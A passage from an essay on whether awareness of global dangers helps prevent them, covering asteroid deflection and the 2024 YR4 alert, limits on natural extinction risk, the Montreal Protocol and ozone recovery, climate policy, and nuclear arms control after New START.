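The best evidence about d comes from NASA's crash of its 580 kg DART spacecraft into Dimorphos at 6.1 km per second on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos is a moonlet 151 m wide that circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatened the Earth. The crash shortened the moonlet's orbit by about 33 minutes, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). The moonlet's speed changed by 2.6 mm per second, or about nine metres an hour.

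So small a push can be enough if it comes early. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel changes how long it takes to go round the Sun, so it arrives a little earlier or later on every lap. Over several laps it ends up about three times as far from its old position as the extra speed alone would carry it. To move it by one Earth radius, 6,371 km, the change in speed must be roughly:

change in speed ≈ 6,371 km ÷ (3 × time left)

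| Time from push to impact | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 13 mm per second |
| 10 years | 6.7 mm per second |
| 25 years | 2.7 mm per second |
| 50 years | 1.3 mm per second |

An impact like DART's would therefore make an asteroid the size of Dimorphos miss the Earth if it came about 26 years before the asteroid was due to hit. With ten years left, it would take two or three such impacts. Astronomers would have to discover the asteroid years before the first impact, because building and flying a spacecraft takes years.

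Size is a bigger obstacle. An asteroid 1 km wide has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos if it is equally dense, so the same impact would change its speed by only 1/290 as much. For an asteroid 10 km wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the change would be 1/290,000 as much. DART tested a defence against asteroids that could destroy a city or a region, but deflecting one that could conceivably kill everyone would probably require nuclear explosives. Beckstead and colleagues say that NASA has analysed this and other options and that some of them would probably work, but nobody has tried a nuclear deflection.

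DART also moved Dimorphos further than models had predicted. Debris flying off the surface adds to the push, and the amount of debris depends on the asteroid's internal structure. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026 and photographed a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. The moonlet now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of boulders, some as big as washing machines, are moving around the two asteroids. Astronomy Now calls Hera's inspection critical for judging how reliable the technique is. The extra push in 2022 was welcome, but anyone with only one chance to deflect an asteroid would want to know the size of the push beforehand.

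### Asteroid 2024 YR4

ATLAS discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth, when it was already fading from view. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych 2025), a review for NASA, automatic systems calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, and a month later the figure passed 1%. That put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale, a ranking from 0 to 10 that combines the probability of impact with the asteroid's size. No asteroid had been rated that high since Apophis in 2004.

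When the probability of impact passed 1%, existing rules required NASA to notify the rest of the US government and the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue a notice. The network did so on 29 January, its first official notice of a possible impact. The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% two days later, and was 0.001% by 25 February.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that it is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions at first form a line 2,000 Earths long, all equally likely, with the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If more observations then shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer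 on it, the chance drops to zero, even though the asteroid's path has not changed.

At least 63 observatories and other instruments, from privately owned telescopes to the largest in the world, contributed observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers tracked it despite wildfires that destroyed the homes of 150 staff at the NASA laboratory that calculates the orbits, and a full moon that stopped observations for about a week in February. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, credit the warning network with sharing out scarce time on large telescopes as the asteroid grew too faint for small ones.

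Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 and throwing out debris that could damage satellites. The James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate that it will pass about 22,900 km from the centre of the Moon. They also rule out an impact with the Earth for the next 100 years.

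The institutions did well. They acted on a probability of 1% under a rule fixed in advance, so nobody had to win a political argument first. But the response consisted mostly of telescope time and emails. A harder test would have come if the asteroid had faded from view with the odds still at 3%. Telescopes on the ground would not have seen it again until 2028, and governments would have had to decide whether to pay for a spacecraft they would probably never need. The asteroid was also never a threat to humanity, because it was only about 60 m wide. That is three times the width of the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, injuring more than 1,500 people.

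A good warning system will also produce many alerts that are not followed by an impact. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) notes that asteroids of this size hit Earth about once every 5,000 years, so an alert giving a 1% chance of impact should happen about once every 50 years. Ninety-nine out of a hundred such alerts would end without an impact, as this one did. More sensitive telescopes will lead to more of these alerts, and officials will have to keep taking them seriously.

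### Survival without foresight

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's long survival without surveys or spacecraft to put a limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the chance of extinction is r every year, the chance of surviving T years is:

(1 − r)^T ≈ e^(−rT)

The genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and earlier relatives, has existed for about two million years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 870,000 a year, the genus would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, and a higher risk would make its survival even less likely. The true risk is therefore probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* alone give a weaker limit of 1 in 87,000 a year.

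The calculation assumes that the risk has been roughly constant and that the record isn't misleading because only survivors can examine it. It is also based on the survival of the whole human genus. Every human species except ours has died out, including the Neanderthals, so the longer record may overstate any single species' chances of survival.

According to *Extinction of the human species*, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, objects that the limit ignores how natural dangers might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. An eruption as large as one that hunter-gatherers survived might now cut off food and power for billions of people. Baum is also unsure how large an asteroid would have to be to make civilisation collapse, and has proposed treating anything over 100 m as a potential global catastrophe. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors*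 (2025) estimates that astronomers have found only 26–34% of objects that size.

The objection that modern society is fragile is strong for collapse but weaker for extinction, because extinction would also require the most self-sufficient people to die. Even if this fragility made natural extinction ten times as likely, the upper limit on its probability would rise only to about 1 in 870 per century.

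At the original limit of 1 in 8,700 per century, all natural dangers together account for less than a thousandth of Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk. Foresight about asteroids works reasonably well, but it reduces a risk that was already tiny.

### Little warning, or no remedy

People could do little about some natural dangers even if they knew about them. Long-period comets spend most of their time far beyond the planets, so astronomers can't list them in advance as they do asteroids. Astronomers discovered the comet Siding Spring in January 2013, 21 months before it passed close to Mars. With one year left before an impact, a small push wouldn't have repeated orbits over which to build up, so moving a comet by one Earth radius would require changing its velocity by about 200 mm per second. That is nearly 80 times the change DART achieved, and the comet could be hundreds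 of times heavier than the asteroid DART hit.

Nobody knows how to stop a very large volcanic eruption, so awareness can help only through stored food and plans for growing more in the cold. Estimates cited in *Extinction of the human species* put eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, at one every 60,000 to six million years. That is a chance of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century, which makes such an eruption 2 to 200 times as likely as an impact by an asteroid over 1 km wide. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. Newer evidence suggests that Toba did not come close to doing so, although scientists once thought it had.

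Humanity also could not stop a star from exploding close enough to strip away much of the ozone layer. Such explosions happen only once every 250 to 500 million years, so being unable to prevent them hardly matters.

### Could deflection make things worse?

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro raised this worry in 1994, and it has some force because the natural risk is so small. If the chance of a large impact this century is 1 in 120,000, even perfect deflection could reduce the risk only by that amount. A 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody would use the technology to cause an equally bad impact would outweigh the benefit.

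Misuse would be difficult, though. An attacker would need an asteroid that already passed close by and would have to aim it precisely, and the first test showed that even the size of a push is hard to predict. Other countries would have years to notice and push it off course again. A state that wanted to destroy an enemy could do so much faster with its nuclear missiles. A well-meant deflection that fell short seems more likely to cause trouble, since it could move the point of impact from one country to another.

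One sensible compromise is to keep searching, but to build powerful deflection systems only once astronomers find something that needs deflecting. There would probably be decades to build one for a large asteroid on a known orbit, but a comet would not leave that much time. The compromise therefore gives up some protection against comets to reduce the risk of misuse.

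## Ozone loss and climate change

Unlike asteroid impacts, ozone loss and climate change are caused by things people want, such as refrigerators, electricity and travel. Scientists described both dangers before most of the harm happened. The harm builds up over decades, and the gases responsible stay in the air long after their release. Governments have largely solved ozone loss but only slowed climate change. People knew about both, so awareness alone can't explain why the response to ozone loss went so much better.

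### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts 10 to 15 km up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. From the 1930s companies sold chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as coolants and later as propellants for spray cans. CFCs don't burn, poison anyone or react with much, which made them safe in a kitchen. It also meant that they lasted long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

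Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

The less reactive compounds give little protection over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air there that is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine back into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns in spring.

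### From the first warning to the treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, before anyone had measured any loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because pumps and other propellants worked well enough, but companies went on selling them for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics. The alarm faded, and between 1979 and 1984 official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from more than 15% to less than 5%.

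In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because modellers had included reactions between gases but not those on cloud particles. They expected a slow, slight thinning, mostly higher up. People had known about the danger and roughly how it would arise for eleven years, but they were still badly wrong about where it would appear and how fast. They discovered the loss because the survey had measured ozone at the same place since the 1950s, long before anybody suspected CFCs.

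Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

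Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Richard Stolarski, who had worked on the chemistry since the 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well and that he had been "pretty naive about the politics". This is one man's recollection, but it is a clear example of an expert who was right about the danger and still showed what Schubert calls sleepwalk bias.

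### The world without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) estimates what the treaty prevented by simulating an atmosphere in which ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Newman also gave the two-thirds figure in Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds up until about 2053, then collapses to near zero within five years, because the air there has become cold enough for the same kind of chemistry that makes the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern summer at the latitudes where much of the world's population lives.

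Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 without the Montreal Protocol. Young and colleagues (2021) modelled how the climate would have changed without the treaty, including the effect of ultraviolet damage to plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide. They found that the world would have warmed by about an extra 2.5°C by 2100, some 1.7°C of it from CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

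All of these figures compare the treaty with a world in which people keep emitting ozone-depleting chemicals despite the damage. In Schubert's terms, they are warnings rather than predictions. With a sixth of the ozone gone and skin cancer rising, governments would surely have acted by 2020. The models therefore probably overstate the effect of this particular treaty, but not the effect of responding at all.

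A late response would still have been a poor substitute for an early one. CFC-12, one of the commonest CFCs, has an average lifetime of just over 100 years in the air, so about 60% of it is still there 50 years after its release:

e^(−50/100) ≈ 0.61

Had governments waited for the harm to become obvious, they would have had to live with it for most of a century.

None of this shows that the treaty prevented extinction. People can cover their skin and stay indoors at midday, but crops, plankton and the animals that depend on them can't, and the effects on food are much harder to work out than the effects on skin. The ozone case is good evidence that awareness can prevent a global disaster, but only indirect evidence about whether it can prevent anything worse.

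### Recovery

Around 230 scientists from 30 countries prepared the last complete official review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). They expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next edition is due at the end of 2026.

A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress because it depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA quotes Newman's estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better measure of progress. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole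 confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that this concentration over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

Most of the remaining trouble comes from emissions that are hard to detect or that the treaty exempts. In the 2010s, monitoring stations detected large, unexplained emissions of CFC-11, years after production should have stopped everywhere. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), the main source was factories in northeastern China, and the emissions dropped sharply after 2018. Most of the rule-breaking stopped after others noticed it.

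Legal emissions may be harder to stop. The treaty lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

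Even a largely successful response needs continued monitoring, and that monitoring is getting worse. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the treaty's fund, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

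### Crutzen's point about bromine

In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds based on bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine destroys about 100 times as much ozone by Crutzen's figure, and about 60 times as much by later estimates, because much less of it gets locked away in unreactive compounds. Crutzen concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky", because he thought bromine compounds would have produced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

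Manufacturers had reason to prefer chlorine to bromine because it is far more abundant and cheaper, but nobody chose it to protect the ozone layer. More than 40 years passed between the first sales of CFCs and the first warning about them. The world got through those years without much damage only because the chemical in use happened to destroy ozone slowly. Awareness of the risk prevented the harm that would have come later.

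### Climate warnings and emissions

The first warnings about carbon dioxide are much older. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, calculated in 1896 that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees, which he thought would be a good thing. In 1965 scientific advisers warned the American president about the gas, and in 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney estimated that a doubling would cause 1.5–4.5°C of warming. James Hansen of NASA told the US Senate in 1988 that warming had already begun, and in 1992 governments signed a convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate.

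Emissions then rose for another three decades. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the latest annual report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives average growth of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, which adds up to about 50%. Since 2016, growth has averaged 0.8% a year. In 2025 the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, the 2025 figure would have been roughly 5 billion tonnes higher.

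Flat emissions don't mean a stable temperature, because carbon dioxide accumulates. Every five years of emissions at today's level raise the eventual peak by about 0.1°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. If emissions stayed where they are until 2100, the total would be roughly:

1.4 + (74 ÷ 5) × 0.1 ≈ 2.9°C

UNEP's projection is very close to this. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports it as 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments also keep their pledges. Current policies would therefore have about the same effect on warming as holding emissions level for the rest of the century.

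UNEP also concluded that the world will now exceed 1.5°C of warming, the lower of the limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The most ambitious path back to 1.5°C would need emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of only 11–15%.

### Why the projections fell

Before the Paris Agreement, some projections of warming were above 4°C. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate summit, contrasts that figure with today's projection of 2.6°C and credits collective progress. The comparison is generous, because 4°C was one of the higher projections for a world without the agreement, while 2.6°C assumes that every government does what it promised. Under current policies, the projection is 2.8°C.

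Some of the fall in projected warming came from correcting projections that had been too high, rather than from averting any warming. Hausfather and Peters (2020) pointed out that the worst of the standard emissions paths, which many researchers had presented as business as usual, assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. That was becoming implausible with or without climate policy. Changes in method also affect the estimates from year to year. In 2025 UNEP lowered its estimate for warming under governments' pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, and attributed 0.1°C of the difference to updated methods. A year later the estimate was back at 2.6°C.

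Cheaper technology accounts for another part. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of UNEP's summary, says that since the Paris Agreement solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than expected. But cheap solar panels are partly a result of awareness. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in the panels' cost between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that expanded the market. Some governments adopted those policies to limit climate change, others to reduce oil imports or build an export industry. American power companies also cut emissions by switching from coal to gas, largely because gas had become cheap.

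Laws aimed directly at emissions have had a measurable but modest effect. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) compared countries as they passed climate laws and estimated that the laws had prevented 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1999 and 2016, about a year's worth of global emissions. By the rule of thumb above, that lowers the peak temperature by about 0.02°C. The reductions were growing, though, and a comparison between countries doesn't count the emissions a law prevents in countries without such a law, for example by helping to make solar power cheap.

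Awareness has probably prevented a few tenths of a degree of warming so far, and will perhaps prevent more by 2100, but nobody can reliably estimate its share of the avoided warming. Its largest effect is through technology, where it is hardest to separate from what ordinary commerce would have produced anyway.

Forecasters don't always underestimate human effort. They badly underestimated the effort that would go into solar power, but those in the 2022 tournament expected far more carbon capture and much cheaper green hydrogen than the world got. Solar panels sell because they produce cheap electricity, whereas hardly anyone would pay to capture carbon from the air if it weren't for the climate. Perhaps people do more than forecasters expect when they have other reasons to buy the remedy, and less when its only benefit is averting the danger.

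### Whether climate change could kill everyone

Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected the worst cases, with few studies of the effects of 3°C or more of warming relative to how likely it is. They estimate that two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070 if emissions are high and the population grows rapidly, compared with about 30 million today. They worry more about famine, war and disease making one another worse than about heat alone. They do not claim that extinction is likely or give it a probability, but they call for research that would make it possible to estimate one.

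Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both looked for a way that warming could directly cause human extinction, and neither found a convincing one. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from climate change this century at about 1 in 1,000. He writes that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas and some high ground would never become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that warming of 7–10°C would do enormous harm, above all in poor tropical countries, but that it is hard to see how this would directly cause civilisation to collapse, partly because farming would remain possible in cooler regions.

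Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied to Kemp and colleagues that climate research already relies too heavily on extreme scenarios. Both complaints can be right. A study that assumes implausibly high coal use and calculates the effect on wheat has an extreme emissions scenario, but it provides little information about what happens when several nuclear-armed countries run short of wheat at once.

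On direct extinction Ord and MacAskill have the better case, since it is hard to name a mechanism that would reach the last people in the coolest places. But warming could also raise other risks. Suppose that it makes every other existential risk 5% more likely, which is an invented figure. With Ord's total of about one in six, it would then add:

1/6 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 120

That is eight times Ord's direct estimate. Ord accepts that climate change can increase other risks in this way, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the effect, which nobody has measured. Almost everyone has heard that the world is warming, but this awareness is limited, because hardly anyone has worked out how warming might contribute to something much worse.

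In an emergency, people could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but this might create new dangers. If another catastrophe interrupted the spraying, the suppressed warming would return within a few years, when people were least able to cope. According to the 2022 ozone assessment, the particles could also deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery.

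### Why ozone was easier

| | Ozone loss | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available within years, some cheaper than CFCs | Cheap for electricity, still costly for steel, cement and flying |
| Producers | A few dozen chemical companies | Thousands of companies, and nearly everybody uses the product |
| Visibility | A hole on satellite maps, with a clear link to skin cancer | A slow rise hidden in the weather |
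| Delay | Recovery takes decades after emissions end | Warming roughly stops when carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, but lasts for centuries |
| Organised opposition | Strong until 1986, then much weaker | Strong since the late 1980s |

Protecting the ozone layer was expected to cost the United States far less than cutting carbon dioxide. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares official and academic estimates for the two treaties. The Montreal Protocol was projected to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, or about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was projected to cost it $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later economists put the damage from warming much higher, and all such estimates depend on the weight given to people in the future.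 But on the figures available at the time, a US government that considered only American interests had a strong reason to protect the ozone layer even if it acted alone, and no comparable reason to cut carbon dioxide.

CFC producers also eventually behaved differently from oil companies. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed controls for years. It came to support an international limit in 1986, when it expected regulation anyway and was well placed to sell substitutes. An oil company has no equally good substitute to sell. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that 63–83% of the warming projections by Exxon's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Exxon was among the best-informed organisations about this danger. Awareness of a danger can lead people to protect their business from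 the response to it, as well as to protect others from harm.

Governments have also obstructed the flow of information. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

Two cases with five differences between them are too few to be sure which difference mattered most. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) provide a third case. Industry adopted them to replace CFCs and their first substitutes. HFCs hardly harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so their damage is as gradual and invisible as carbon dioxide's. Their manufacturers, though, are the same kind of companies that made CFCs. Governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in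 2023 and fell in 2024. The 2022 assessment estimates that compliance will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

So governments can act fairly quickly against a danger nobody can see, provided that there are few producers and they have something else to sell. The treaty covering HFCs also helped, because it already had a fund, technical experts and decades of practice. Still, the case suggests that visibility mattered less than the cost of substitutes and the number of producers.

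### The psychology of gradual threats

People often explain the weak response to climate change by saying that humans are bad at fearing slow threats. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in a 2006 newspaper article that human brains respond to threats that are intentional, immoral, immediate and sudden, and that global warming is none of these. The Wilson Center's claim about how brains evolved is based on this idea. It is plausible, but Gilbert offered an evolutionary explanation without reporting a test of it.

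Moore and colleagues (2019) used about two billion Twitter posts to measure how often Americans remarked on unusual temperatures. They found that people's sense of normal weather is based on the weather two to eight years earlier. If each decade is a little hotter, then, hardly any year will feel remarkable. Posts still became more negative in unusual weather after people had stopped remarking on it, so the weather still bothered them. The posts don't show whether people who stop posting about the heat also stop voting on it.

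In a more direct experiment, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some people a graph of a town's rising winter temperatures and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. Both reflected the same warming, but those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change nearly one point higher on a ten-point scale. People do seem to react more to a change that looks abrupt. However, the difference is modest, and it came from how the researchers presented the information, which is much easier to change than how people naturally react.

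People also misunderstand how carbon dioxide accumulates. John Sterman (2008) asked graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to draw a path for emissions that would make carbon dioxide in the air level off. 84% drew a path that could not work, typically because their emissions levelled off far above the rate at which nature removes carbon dioxide. This is like expecting a bath to stop filling because someone has stopped opening the tap any further. Someone who makes this mistake can be worried about the climate and still think there is plenty of time.

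Other evidence suggests that people do care about slow dangers. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same people in Britain before and during the Covid-19 pandemic and found little sign that the new crisis had pushed the climate out of their minds, as would be expected if people had a limited supply of worry. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries by Andre and colleagues (2024), 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would do the same. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the true willingness is doubtless lower. But the gap suggests that many people hold back because they expect others to hold back, which is a problem of cooperation more than of perception.

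The psychological explanation also fits ozone loss poorly, since the ozone layer, like the climate, changed gradually and out of sight. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) argued that the public grasped the problem because of a simple image, a shield with a hole in it that let in dangerous rays. That image may well have helped. But the hole is a region of thin ozone that comes and goes with the seasons, and people saw it as a sudden breach only because scientists called it a "hole" and coloured in the maps.

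## Nuclear weapons

If Gilbert is right, people should find nuclear attack much more frightening than global warming, because it would be sudden and intentional. People have known what the weapons do since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. If people fail to act mainly because slow dangers don't frighten them, they should have dealt with this one long ago, but nine countries still have nuclear weapons. However, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and people have worked hard to prevent it.

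### What people did about the danger

The main response was deterrence, in which a country threatens to retaliate so terribly that nobody dares to attack it. This works only if the other side knows what would happen, so deterrence depends on awareness more directly than any other defence against a catastrophe. But it also requires countries to keep the weapons. To ensure they could retaliate in time, the United States and the Soviet Union kept missiles ready to launch within minutes and built satellites and radars to watch for an attack. This discouraged deliberate attacks but made an accidental war more likely.

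Other measures followed frightening events. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. They also agreed with Britain to stop testing weapons in the atmosphere, largely because the public was worried about fallout.

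President John F. Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire them, and those that had them promised in return to work towards disarmament. Sweden and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes, and South Africa later dismantled six finished bombs. Kennedy's warning seems to have helped prevent the outcome it described, though some countries stopped mainly because the United States had promised to protect them.

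The number of warheads has also fallen by more than four-fifths, from over 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Swedish research institute's yearbook. But awareness can't be the whole explanation, because people knew about the danger just as well in 1966, and the Soviet arsenal still grew more than fivefold over the next twenty years. Most of the reduction came after relations between the superpowers improved and the Soviet Union collapsed.

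Cutting warheads by four-fifths limits the damage a nuclear war would do, but it does not necessarily reduce the chance of war by as much. That chance depends more on how often crises occur and how ready the missiles are to launch. SIPRI estimates that countries keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert.

### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Treaties had limited these weapons in some form since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

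Russia had offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did.

Both countries could quickly deploy more weapons if this restraint ended. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 weapons onto its bombers, starting within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. If both countries loaded everything they could, which is unlikely, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. But without inspections or data exchanges, each side will find it harder to tell what the other is doing, and military planners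 tend to assume the worst.

The worldwide number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country. France has also ordered an increase and will no longer publish the size of its arsenal. In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

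The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same declaration in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

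Trump told Fox News that morning that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He added that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. He evidently understood that the arsenal was far larger than it needed to be, so ignorance was not the obstacle. Each country wants the others to move first, and their arsenals are so unequal that they cannot easily agree on what a fair cut would be. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, gives these estimates:

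| | Warheads in the stockpile | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (2023) | 659 (2022) |
| Russia | about 4,600 | 540 (2022) |
| China | more than 600 | about 492 (2025) |

The three countries are much closer in their numbers of missiles and bombers than in their numbers of warheads. Lewis therefore suggests that each president simply pledge to stay below New START's old limit of 700 missiles and bombers. No country would have to dismantle anything, and the three could verify compliance mostly by satellite. The pledge would not stop them from putting more warheads on each missile, but it might allow more time for negotiations.

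It is also in doubt whether countries will keep refraining from nuclear tests. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear explosive this century. In late 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether this meant nuclear explosions. The United States has since accused China of testing secretly. In September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests.

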